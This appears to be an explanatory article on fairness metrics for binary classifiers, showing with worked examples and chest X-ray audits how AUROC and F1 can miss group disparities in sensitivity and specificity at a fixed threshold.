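# Why AUROC and F1 can miss group disparities that accuracy and sensitivity show

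## Scores, thresholds and what each measure counts

A binary classifier is a statistical model that sorts cases into two classes, such as malignant and benign tumours, or borrowers who will repay a loan and those who will default. Most classifiers first give each case a score, which is higher the more likely the case is to be positive. A positive case is one that has the thing the model predicts, whether or not that is desirable, such as cancer, a new arrest or a matching face. The classifier then predicts positive for cases that score at or above a threshold and negative for the rest.

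To check whether a classifier serves two groups equally well, such as women and men, people usually compute a performance measure for each group and compare the results. The answer can depend on the measure. Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and F1 are threshold-dependent, which means they count right and wrong yes/no predictions at one threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is threshold-free and depends only on how the scores order the cases.

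Groups with similar AUROCs can still get quite different decisions once a threshold is applied. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) uses the gap between groups' AUROCs as its main fairness measure because it needs no threshold, and thresholds vary between users. That measure can miss differences like those in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), which evaluates four models that predict whether patients will stay on medication for opioid use disorder. AUROCs were broadly comparable across groups defined by race, ethnicity and age, but the rates of correct and false alarms differed at the chosen threshold. An auditor who looked only at the AUROC gap would have seen modest differences and might not have checked further.

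### From a score to a yes or no

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) evaluates ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The data cover 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. The estimate helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery, and advanced surgery is usually recommended when the estimated probability is 10% or more.

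Using a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every malignant tumour that gets the right one. This is reasonable if missing a cancer is about nine times as bad as operating too extensively on a benign growth. Clinicians from several countries, when asked, gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. The choice depends on how one weighs the two harms, so two hospitals with the same model can reasonably choose different thresholds.

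Once the threshold is in place, every woman falls into one of four cells. Statisticians call the resulting table a confusion matrix.

| | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (10% or more) | 414 true positives (TP) | 164 false positives (FP) |
| Not flagged | 20 false negatives (FN) | 296 true negatives (TN) |

All the threshold-dependent measures come from these four counts.

| Measure | Formula | ADNEX at 10% |
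|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (true positive rate, recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.95 |
| Specificity (one minus the false positive rate) | TN / (TN + FP) | 0.64 |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.72 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | 0.79 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.82 |

Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of patients in the group who are truly positive. It is calculated as (TP + FN) divided by the number of patients in the group, here 49%, and does not depend on the model.

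Sensitivity uses only the malignant column and specificity only the benign one. If the hospital saw twice as many women with benign tumours of the same kinds, neither measure would change. Precision uses the top row, which includes cells from both columns, so it depends on prevalence. Accuracy uses all four cells. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity), which simplifies to the formula in the table and does not include true negatives.

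A score is calibrated when it matches observed frequencies, so about 30% of cases that score 0.3 are positive. This means P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s, where S is the score and Y is 1 for positive cases and 0 for negative ones. Calibration within groups requires this equation to hold in each group. ADNEX was not well calibrated on these 894 women. The number of malignant tumours was 23% higher than the sum of its predicted probabilities, even though its AUROC was high, at 0.91.

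Equalized odds is a fairness requirement on the yes/no predictions. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, define it as independence between the prediction Ŷ and group membership A once the true outcome is known:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1.

The equation requires groups to have equal sensitivity (y = 1) and equal false positive rates (y = 0), and therefore equal specificity. *Common fairness metrics*, a guide for the open-source library Fairlearn, measures a violation by the larger of the gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) points out that a single threshold for all groups usually cannot satisfy the equation.

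The word "discrimination" has two meanings in this literature. Van Calster and colleagues, like statisticians generally, use it for a model's ability to separate positives from negatives, so more of it is better. Hardt and colleagues use it for unfair treatment. When a medical paper reports equal discrimination for Black and white patients, it means that the AUROCs or similar measures were equal, but some patients may still be treated unfairly.

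### The ROC curve, point by point

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold, so drawing it doesn't require choosing one.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a small data set that makes the construction concrete. One reader looked at CT images from 109 patients with neurological problems, 51 of them truly abnormal and 58 normal, and rated each image from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). The rating is the score. Start with the strictest rule, which flags only images with a 5, and relax it one step at a time:

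| Flag ratings of | Abnormal images flagged | Sensitivity | Normal images flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33 of 51 | 0.65 | 2 of 58 | 0.03 |
| 4 or more | 44 of 51 | 0.86 | 13 of 58 | 0.22 |
| 3 or more | 46 of 51 | 0.90 | 19 of 58 | 0.33 |
| 2 or more | 48 of 51 | 0.94 | 25 of 58 | 0.43 |
| 1 or more | 51 of 51 | 1.00 | 58 of 58 | 1.00 |

These are five points of the curve, and the sixth is the origin, where the rule flags nothing. Straight lines between neighbouring points complete the curve, and the area under it is 0.893. A score that ordered images at random would give a diagonal line and an area of 0.5, while one that ranked every abnormal image above every normal one would give an area of 1.

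The area has a second meaning that is easier to think with. Lower the threshold gradually, and each time it passes a normal image the curve moves one small step to the right, by 1/58 of the width of the plot. The height of the curve at that step is the share of abnormal images that have already passed the threshold, which is to say the share that scored higher than this normal image. Adding up the 58 thin strips therefore averages, over all normal images, the share of abnormal images that outscore them. If an abnormal and a normal image tie, the curve moves up and right together along a slope, and half of the corresponding little rectangle lies under it. So

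AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of a random positive case and S⁻ that of a random negative one. In the CT data there are 51 × 58 = 2,958 pairs of one abnormal and one normal image. Counting a correctly ordered pair as 1 and a tie as ½ gives 2,642, and 2,642 / 2,958 is 0.893 again.

Hanley and McNeil note that this equivalence holds whatever the shape of the score distributions. They also calculate how much an estimated area varies from sample to sample, and for these 109 images the standard error is 0.032. For two independent groups of that size and quality, the standard error of the difference between their AUROCs would be about 0.045, so a gap of a few hundredths would be very weak evidence of a real disparity.

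### Shifting one group's scores leaves its AUROC alone

If we replace every score s in one group with g(s), where g is a strictly increasing function, the higher of any two scores in that group stays higher. For example, g could subtract 0.5 from every score or divide every score by 100.

The within-group AUROC, which uses only pairs from the same group, cannot change. If a positive person in the group has score p and a negative person has score n, then g(p) > g(n) exactly when p > n, and g(p) = g(n) exactly when p = n, because g is strictly increasing. Each pair therefore keeps its value of 1, ½ or 0, so the AUROC, which is the average of these values over all pairs, stays the same.

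The whole ROC curve is also unchanged. A threshold of g(t) on the new scores flags exactly the people whom a threshold of t flagged on the old ones, so every point on the old curve is also on the new one, at threshold g(t) instead of t.

A hospital or court that uses one threshold for everybody will not adjust it when one group's scores shift. If the group's scores drop by d, its sensitivity at the common threshold t goes from P(S⁺ ≥ t) to P(S⁺ ≥ t + d), as if its threshold had risen by d. Any positives who had scored between t and t + d are no longer flagged, which lowers sensitivity, and neither are any negatives in that range, which raises specificity. The group therefore moves to a lower point on the same ROC curve.

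Auditors can compare sensitivity and specificity as a rough check on whether a score shift explains a disparity. If two groups have the same ROC curve, the group with lower sensitivity at a common threshold must have specificity at least as high as the other's. If a group has both lower sensitivity and lower specificity, a score shift cannot be the whole explanation. The model must also separate that group's positives from its negatives less well over at least part of that curve.

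In an extreme example, Van Calster and colleagues divide all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100. The AUROC stays at 0.91, but no woman's estimate can then exceed 1%, so at the 10% threshold sensitivity falls from 0.95 to zero and specificity rises to 1. In a more realistic example, they refit the probabilities to correct the underestimation. The refit kept the patients in the same order, so it could not improve the AUROC. Sensitivity rose, specificity and precision fell, and accuracy and F1 became markedly worse, although the probabilities were now closer to the truth.

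### Two groups, one threshold

Scores can shift for one group and not for another. Suppose group A's negatives have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and its positives follow N(1.5,1). Group B has the same distributions shifted down by 0.5, so its negatives follow N(−0.5,1) and its positives follow N(1,1). Both groups have a prevalence of 20% and the same threshold of 1.0.

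Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. In group A, the difference between a random positive's score and a random negative's has mean 1.5 and variance 2, so the AUROC is Φ(1.5/√2) = 0.856. Group B has the same mean difference and the same AUROC. Group A's sensitivity is the share of N(1.5, 1) at or above the threshold of 1.0, which is Φ(0.5). The other rates follow in the same way.

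| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| Sensitivity | Φ(0.5) = 0.69 | Φ(0) = 0.50 |
| Specificity | Φ(1.0) = 0.84 | Φ(1.5) = 0.93 |
| Precision at 20% prevalence | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| F1 at 20% prevalence | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Accuracy at 20% prevalence | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy at 50% prevalence | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The model misses half of group B's positives and fewer than a third of group A's. This is an equalized odds gap of 0.19 on Fairlearn's measure, and it is serious if being positive means having a disease that needs treatment. The AUROCs don't reflect this difference, which can grow without changing them. Group B's sensitivity would be 0.31 with a shift of 1.0 and 0.07 with a shift of 2.0, but its AUROC would stay at 0.856.

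F1 depends on the threshold, but it differs by only 0.03 between the groups. Group B has lower sensitivity but higher precision, because the model flags fewer of its members and is right about a larger share of those it flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so the higher precision offsets most of the loss in sensitivity.

Accuracy is misleading here because it is higher for the group whose positives the model misses more often. At 20% prevalence, each group of 1,000 people has 200 positives and 800 negatives. The model misses 62 positives and raises 127 false alarms in group A, compared with 100 misses and 53 false alarms in group B. Accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, so it is higher for group B, which has 153 errors in total, than for group A, which has 189.

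The last row of the table shows how fragile that ranking is. Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, as *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* derives, and the weights come from the prevalence in the sample:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity.

At 20% prevalence, accuracy gives specificity four times the weight of sensitivity, which favors group B. At 50% the weights are equal and group A scores higher, 0.77 against 0.72, though the model classifies everyone as before. The order flips at a prevalence of about 32%. When only a fifth of people are positive, an accuracy of 0.81 means little, because a rule that flagged nobody would reach 0.80.

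Groups with equal error rates can still differ in accuracy if their prevalence differs. For example, if two groups both have the sensitivity and specificity of group A, but prevalence is 10% in one and 50% in the other, their accuracies are 0.83 and 0.77. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, class accuracy as prevalence-dependent and sensitivity, specificity and AUROC as prevalence-independent. In their chest X-ray data, prevalence ranged from 8% to 61% across the subgroups their algorithm found, and they acknowledge that this may explain part of the spread in accuracy.

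In this example, checking calibration would have alerted an auditor to the shift. A person in group A who scores exactly 1.0 has a 27% chance of being positive, while a person in group B with the same score has a 44% chance, so members of group B have to be at much higher actual risk before the model flags them. The cross-group AUROC (xAUC) also shows the shift. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) defines it as the chance that a random positive from one group outscores a random negative from the other. Here it is 0.92 for group A's positives and 0.76 for group B's.

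In principle, the disparity is simple to fix. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.5 gives it the same sensitivity and specificity as group A. Hardt and colleagues call two groups' ROC curves "matching" if they contain the same points, and "identical" if each threshold also gives the same point in both groups. The curves for A and B match but are not identical, and only identical curves guarantee equalized odds at a common threshold. Fairlearn's *Plotting ROC curves by sensitive feature* recommends drawing one curve per group and notes that the user can then tune the threshold for each. The usual plot does not label the thresholds, though, so it does not show whether matching curves are also identical.

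Real groups rarely differ by such a simple shift. Hardt and colleagues examined a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with repayment as the positive outcome and the same cutoff of 620 for every group. Black borrowers who would have repaid were much less likely to clear the cutoff than white or Asian ones. The ROC curves also differed, and the score predicted repayment best for white borrowers. Separate cutoffs therefore could not have equalized both error rates without some randomness in who got a loan.

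### Equal decisions, unequal AUROCs

AUROC can also differ between groups when the measures at a given threshold are equal. A hypothetical group C has negatives distributed as N(0,1) and normally distributed positives with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. At the threshold of 1.0, its specificity is Φ(1.0) = 0.84 and its sensitivity is Φ((2 − 1)/2) = Φ(0.5) = 0.69, the same as in group A, so the two ROC curves share that point. If prevalence is also equal, the groups have the same precision, accuracy and F1. Yet group C's AUROC is Φ(2/√5) = 0.81, against 0.86 for group A.

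The lower AUROC reflects results at other thresholds, but it does not describe every one of them. At a threshold of 0, the model finds 93% of group A's positives and 84% of group C's, but at 2.0 it finds 31% and 50%. The two groups have the same specificity at each threshold. In *AUC Optimization vs. Error Rate Minimization*, Cortes and Mohri found that AUROC rises with accuracy on average but varies among models with the same error rate.

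Curves that cross like this can also enclose equal areas, which is why *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) suggests comparing whole curves. If the mean of group C's positives rises from 2 to 2.37, its AUROC becomes 0.856, the same as group A's. Sensitivity is then 0.75 in group C and 0.69 in group A at a threshold of 1.0, and 0.88 and 0.93 respectively at a threshold of 0. Separate thresholds would not help much, because the curves meet at only one point (sensitivity about 0.81, specificity about 0.74), apart from the ends where the model flags everyone or no one. A hospital that needed to catch 95% of cases in both groups would have to accept more false alarms in group C.

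## A chest X-ray audit where AUROC matched and sensitivity did not

Bissoto and colleagues trained a neural network to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on chest X-rays and compared its performance across groups of patients. They used CheXpert Plus, a data set of 223,228 chest X-rays with patient demographics, and kept 22,281 of the images for testing. They applied the same classification threshold, 0.5, to every patient.

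On the whole test set, the network had an AUROC of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.94, but its sensitivity was only 0.47, so it missed more than half of the enlarged hearts. The table gives the results by race, with ± marking the half-width of each 95% confidence interval. The last three rows are reconstructed from the rounded figures above them and do not appear in the audit.

| | White | Asian | Black |
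|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 12,635 | 2,418 | 1,164 |
| AUROC | 0.85 ± 0.01 | 0.86 ± 0.02 | 0.86 ± 0.03 |
| Sensitivity | 0.43 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.05 | 0.60 ± 0.06 |
| Specificity | 0.94 ± 0.01 | 0.93 ± 0.01 | 0.89 ± 0.02 |
| Accuracy | 0.87 ± 0.01 | 0.86 ± 0.01 | 0.83 ± 0.02 |
| Prevalence (reconstructed) | 14% | 16% | 21% |
| Precision (reconstructed) | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| F1 (reconstructed) | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

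The network found 60% of the enlarged hearts among Black patients and 43% among white patients, although its AUROCs for the two groups differed by only 0.01. An audit based on AUROC alone would have missed this gap. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) audits models on another large X-ray collection by subtracting the overall AUROC from each subgroup's. For this network, the same subtraction gives 0.00 for Black patients and −0.01 for white patients. That paper uses AUROC partly to keep differences in prevalence from distorting the comparison, but sensitivity and specificity have the same advantage.

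### Why this looks like a score shift

Sensitivity is higher and specificity is lower for Black patients than for white patients, but the AUROCs are nearly equal. A score shift produces this pattern, and here the scores are generally higher for Black patients.

A rough calculation supports this reading. If positives and negatives in each group have normally distributed scores with the same spread, the sensitivity and specificity in the table imply AUROCs of 0.85 for Black patients and 0.84 for white patients, close to the reported values. Under the same assumption, lowering the threshold for white patients until their specificity also fell to 0.89 would raise their sensitivity from 0.43 to about 0.56. A shift could account for about 0.13 of the 0.17 gap in sensitivity, and the remaining 0.04 is within the margin of error for Black patients. Confirming this would require the score distributions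 or the full ROC curves, since curves with equal areas can still cross.

The shift may reflect a difference in prevalence rather than an error. Cardiomegaly was more common in Black patients' images, and a model that estimates risk correctly gives higher scores, on average, to a group with more disease. Asian patients fall between the other two groups on prevalence, sensitivity and specificity, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

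AUROC did differ between age groups, at 0.83 for patients over 60 and 0.88 for younger patients. The older group also had lower sensitivity (0.45 against 0.51) and lower specificity (0.92 against 0.95), so a score shift cannot be the whole explanation. AUROC also differed by the direction of the X-ray beam. It was 0.90 when the beam entered through the patient's back and 0.85 when it entered through the chest, a view that magnifies the outline of the heart and makes cardiomegaly harder to judge.

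### Which group is worse off

The network missed 57% of enlarged hearts in white patients and 40% in Black patients. It raised false alarms on 6% of white patients' images without an enlarged heart and 11% of Black patients'. Which group is worse off depends on whether missed disease or false alarms matter more.

If 15% of 1,000 images from each group showed cardiomegaly, roughly the prevalence in the whole test set, the network would miss about 26 more enlarged hearts among white patients and raise about 43 more false alarms among Black patients. White patients are therefore worse off if a miss is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm, as it is at the nine-to-one ratio behind ADNEX's 10% threshold. A threshold of 0.5 on calibrated scores implies a ratio of one to one, at which Black patients are worse off. Bissoto and colleagues used 0.5 without tying it to a clinical decision,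 so the audit doesn't show which ratio is right. Earlier research on chest X-ray models found more missed diagnoses in under-served groups, so the direction of the gap can differ between models.

Accuracy favors white patients, 0.87 to 0.83, but much of that difference comes from prevalence. The network is better at recognizing normal hearts than enlarged ones, so its accuracy falls as prevalence rises. Rearranging the formula for accuracy gives the prevalence in each group:

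prevalence = (specificity − accuracy) / (specificity − sensitivity).

Prevalence works out to 0.07/0.51, or 14%, for white patients and 0.06/0.29, or 21%, for Black patients. If prevalence were 21% in both groups and each group's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, accuracy would be 0.83 in both. If prevalence were 14% in both, accuracy would be 0.87 for white patients and 0.85 for Black patients.

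F1 shows a gap in this case, at about 0.59 for Black patients and 0.48 for white patients. The inputs have only two decimals, so the true values could lie between 0.55 and 0.63 for Black patients and between 0.44 and 0.50 for white patients, but these ranges don't overlap. In the earlier example of groups A and B, higher precision offset most of the loss in sensitivity. White patients don't have higher precision here, because their prevalence is lower. With a prevalence of 21%, their precision would be 0.65 instead of 0.53 and their F1 would be 0.52. Roughly a third of the F1 gap therefore comes from prevalence and the rest from the error rates.

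### How the audit tested the differences

Bissoto and colleagues compared each subgroup with all the test images outside it. For instance, they compared Black patients' images with everyone else's, not just with white patients'.

For accuracy, sensitivity and specificity they used a two-proportion test, which divides the difference between two rates by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

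where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, p is the rate in both groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images. For sensitivity, only images with cardiomegaly count. The reconstructed prevalences suggest about 240 such images from Black patients and 3,080 from everyone else, with sensitivities of 0.60 and 0.46. This gives a z of about 4.2. If the two rates were really equal, a difference this large would occur by chance about three times in 100,000.

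AUROC needs another test because it is an average over pairs, and pairs that share an image are not independent. DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, introduced the usual method. Cleves (2002), in *Comparative assessment of three common algorithms for estimating the variance*, sets out the calculation for a single AUROC:

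1. For each positive image, find the share of negative images that it outscores, counting ties as half. The mean of these shares is the AUROC.
2. For each negative image, find the share of positive images that outscore it. The mean is again the AUROC.
3. Calculate the variance of the first set of shares, S₁₀, and of the second set, S₀₁.
4. With m positive and n negative images, the variance of the AUROC is S₁₀/m + S₀₁/n.

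The method makes no assumption about the shape of the score distributions. DeLong and colleagues designed it mainly for two tests given to the same patients, where the two AUROCs tend to rise and fall together and the calculation needs a covariance term. As MedCalc's *Comparison of ROC Curves*, a software manual, explains, that term is zero for separate groups of patients. The test statistic is then

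z = (AUROC₁ − AUROC₂) / √(Var₁ + Var₂).

In Cleves's simulations, the estimated standard errors were close to the true ones once there were about 30 positives and 30 negatives with continuous scores. In smaller samples they tended to be too low.

Running dozens of tests will produce some false positives, so the audit applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons (*Etymologia*, 2015). With 17 comparisons, a result needs a p-value below 0.05/17, or about 0.003, which corresponds to a z of about 3.0. Critics consider the correction too conservative when there are many tests, because it makes real differences easier to miss (*Etymologia*, 2015).

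### What the significance counts mean

After correction, sensitivity differed significantly in 6 of the 17 subgroups defined by patient or image metadata, and accuracy differed significantly in 8. Bissoto and colleagues report only one significant AUROC difference in all their experiments, in a group that an algorithm had found.

Wide AUROC intervals in small groups only partly explain why the audit found gaps in sensitivity but not in AUROC. In every metadata subgroup, the AUROC interval is narrower than the sensitivity interval. For Black patients, the half-widths are 0.03 for AUROC and 0.06 for sensitivity. Sensitivity uses only the positive images and counts each as a hit or a miss, while AUROC also uses the negatives and gives each positive partial credit for how high it ranks. However, AUROC intervals are often wider than accuracy intervals, and an AUROC difference for Black patients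 would have needed to be about 0.05 to be significant in the corrected test.

The AUROC result for Black and white patients is therefore informative. Combining their two intervals puts Black patients' AUROC between 0.02 lower and 0.04 higher than white patients'. If the network had reached a sensitivity of 0.60 for Black patients at a specificity of 0.94, the specificity it had for white patients, then under the same normal model Black patients' AUROC would have been about 0.90, slightly above their interval of 0.83 to 0.89.

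None of this proves that the AUROCs are equal. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* recommends equivalence testing to check whether any difference is too small to matter in practice. An auditor first has to choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. On these figures, the AUROCs for Black and white patients would count as equivalent at a margin of 0.05 but not at 0.03.

The audit's count of one significant AUROC difference is also hard to reconcile with its own intervals. The two age groups, which together make up nearly the whole dataset, have AUROCs of 0.88 ± 0.01 and 0.83 ± 0.01. This gap implies a z of about 7, or more than 3.5 even with the least favorable rounding, so it should have remained significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The count is therefore weak evidence that AUROC differences were rare.

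Two of the listed specificities are also wrong. Accuracy must lie between sensitivity and specificity, but for images with edema (fluid in the lungs), the accuracy is 0.80, the sensitivity 0.47 and the specificity 0.10. For lung lesions, the three figures are 0.92, 0.44 and 0.03. The two specificities would make sense as false positive rates, in which case the correct specificities would be 0.90 and 0.97. The race rows don't have this inconsistency.

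A more general problem is that both the two-proportion test and DeLong's test treat images as independent, though many come from the same patient. *CheXpert Plus* (2024), the paper that introduced the data set, counts 64,725 patients, or about 3.4 images each. The audit's methods section describes no adjustment for this. The model will often detect the same enlarged heart in two X-rays or miss it in both, so the data contain less information than the number of images suggests. A correlation of 0.5 between results for the same patient's images, for example, would leave the estimated gap unchanged but lower the z for Black patients' sensitivity from 4.2 to about 2.8, just short of the corrected cut-off.

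*Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how ignoring dependence can make test results misleading in a different setting, cross-validation, where models are trained on overlapping data. In its simulations, DeLong's test found a difference between equally good models 21% of the time instead of the expected 5%. A simple precaution for X-rays is to use one image per patient, as *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) did in an audit of another cardiomegaly model. That audit found similar false positive rates for women and men but a possible gap in sensitivity.

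### Groups found by clustering

Age, sex and race may not be what makes an image hard for a model. Subgroup discovery looks for groups without relying on such labels. Bissoto and colleagues used a simplified version of an algorithm called DOMINO, which works as follows:

1. CLIP, a model trained on ordinary pictures and their captions, turns each X-ray into a list of numbers that describes its appearance. A standard technique, principal component analysis, then shortens the list.
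2. The algorithm adds the cardiomegaly network's own prediction for the image.
3. A mixture model sorts the validation images, a set separate from the test images, into 15 clusters that are similar in both appearance and prediction.
4. The fitted model assigns each test image to one of the clusters.

The mixture model is fitted using the quantity

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ,

where Sⱼ is cluster j, zᵢ describes the appearance of image i, and ŷᵢ is the network's prediction for it. The exponent γ sets how much the predictions count relative to appearance. In earlier work on the same data, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, set it to 10. The true diagnoses play no part in the clustering.

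The 15 clusters, labelled A0 to A14, differed far more than the metadata subgroups did. Bissoto and colleagues found sensitivities as low as 0.10 and as high as 0.98, and AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.89. Four of them illustrate the range:

| Cluster | Main characteristics | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | Positive predictions | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
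| A0 | Men with a high body mass index | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| A10 | Positive predictions, pacemakers, beam from behind | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| A1 | Healthy men, side views | 0.44 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

A5 is the only cluster whose AUROC difference the audit reports as significant. The network flagged nearly every image in this cluster, whether or not the heart was enlarged. But the algorithm groups images partly by the network's predictions, so some clusters will consist mostly of flagged images. Any such cluster has a sensitivity near 1 and a specificity near 0, however well the network performs overall.

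This selection can also lower the AUROC. A group of images that all have high scores lacks the easy negatives with low scores, so the remaining images are harder to rank. Under the earlier normal model, with the test set's overall sensitivity and specificity, the AUROC among all flagged images would be about 0.68 and their prevalence about 58%. A5 has an AUROC of 0.67 and a prevalence of about 61%. A random sample of flagged images would give similar results, so A5's poor results are not good evidence of a hidden group of patients for whom the network performs badly.

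When Bissoto and colleagues replaced CLIP with BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and text, most clusters changed, but one again had an accuracy of 0.61, an AUROC of 0.67 and a sensitivity of 0.96. In the 2025 experiments, giving predictions more weight when forming clusters widened the performance gaps between them. Fitting the clusters on separate validation images does not remove this effect, because the algorithm still uses each test image's prediction to assign it to a cluster.

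A0's sensitivity is far below the average of 0.47 while its specificity is about average, so a score shift alone would not explain the result. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending such patients' images for manual review. But judging by the confidence interval for sensitivity, A0 has fewer than 40 images with cardiomegaly, and the network found about four of them. A0's AUROC is 0.77 ± 0.06, and its difference from the overall figure has a p-value of about 0.004, which would be significant in a single test but not after a correction for 15 comparisons. The wide interval may well have hidden a real difference in AUROC for this cluster.

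A10 and A1 show the same pattern as the race comparison, but more sharply. Both have an AUROC of 0.87, but A10 has a sensitivity of 0.77 and a specificity of 0.76, while A1 has a sensitivity of 0.44 and a specificity of 0.97. Part of this difference is built in, because A10 is defined partly by high predictions. Another possible cause is that the network learned to treat pacemakers as a sign of an enlarged heart. To test this, Bissoto and colleagues retrained the network to do better on its worst group, using membership of A10 as the group label. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on images with known pacemaker labels, but there were only 200 of these, so the evidence of improvement is tentative.

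The algorithm can find hidden groups when their effect is strong. Bissoto and colleagues added two artificial marks, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, mostly to training images with cardiomegaly so the network would learn to rely on them. The algorithm had no information about the marks but still separated images with neither, either or both. Clusters that don't come from artificial marks are harder to interpret. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that groups found this way may have no clear clinical meaning, and no characteristic fully explained several of its 15 clusters. For example, A1 and A13 had similar profiles, but accuracy differed by 6 percentage points between them.

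## Missed diagnoses in chest X-ray models and the choice of threshold

A model that misses an enlarged heart may still flag another disease in the same image. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured a more dangerous error, underdiagnosis, in which a model labels an ill patient healthy. If a hospital used such a model to decide who sees a doctor first, that patient would go to the back of the queue. A patient with the wrong diagnosis would at least get care, and a clinician could correct the mistake.

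The researchers trained networks on three public collections of chest X-rays, separately and combined: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital (371,858 images), CheXpert from Stanford (223,648) and ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health (112,120). They compared groups by sex and age in every collection, and in MIMIC-CXR also by race, ethnicity and insurance, with Medicaid as a rough sign of low income. They also looked at intersections of two groups, such as Black women.

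Their analysis uses the label "no finding", which is positive when an image has no disease label. A positive case is therefore a healthy patient, and the underdiagnosis rate of group a is the label's false positive rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a),

where Y = 1 means "no finding". Sensitivity is the share of healthy patients whom the model clears.

The study used the same threshold for all groups, the one that maximized F1. *Medical Imaging Algorithms Exacerbate Biases in Underdiagnosis*, an earlier version by Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, adds that they chose it on the validation images. Maximizing F1 does not account for how harmful a missed disease is. For the "no finding" label, F1 is 2TP divided by the sum of the number of patients given that label and the number who are truly healthy. Labeling one more patient "no finding", when that patient's probability of being healthy is p,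 adds 1 to the denominator and on average 2p to the numerator, so F1 rises if p is more than half the current F1. With calibrated scores, the best threshold is therefore half the best F1 and can never exceed 0.5. If the best F1 were 0.6, the model would clear a patient with only a 30% chance of being healthy.

In MIMIC-CXR, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid. Rates were often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert and in the combined data. But in ChestX-ray14, rates were higher for men and for patients over 80, though the test set had only 37 "no finding" images from that age group.

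Groups with more underdiagnosis usually had less overdiagnosis: the model labelled a smaller share of their healthy patients as ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence of selective underdiagnosis, since random errors would have raised both rates. A shift towards higher "no finding" scores produces the same pattern.

### Age, prevalence and wrong labels

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied that the study could not separate bias in the models from bias in the data, in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*. Groups differed in age and in how often they had no disease. In CheXpert, 7% of white women and 9% of Black women over 40 had the label "no finding", compared with 15% and 21% of those under 40. A model that estimates the probability of "no finding" well gives younger women higher scores, so a single threshold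 labels more of them "no finding", whether they are healthy or ill. Resampling the data or adjusting the thresholds can correct this, because the same image features indicate the same disease in every group.

Wrong labels are harder to correct. If doctors miss disease more often in one group, some images from that group are labelled "no finding" while similar images from other groups are labelled as diseased, and the model learns this inconsistency. The test labels come from the same records and contain the same errors, so a model that has learned to miss disease may look fair, while one that detects it correctly appears to make mistakes. Bernhardt and colleagues consider relabelling the images the most effective remedy, and possibly the only one. Software extracted the labels from radiology reports, and its F1 for "no finding" in CheXpert was only 0.76 when judged against radiologists' annotations.

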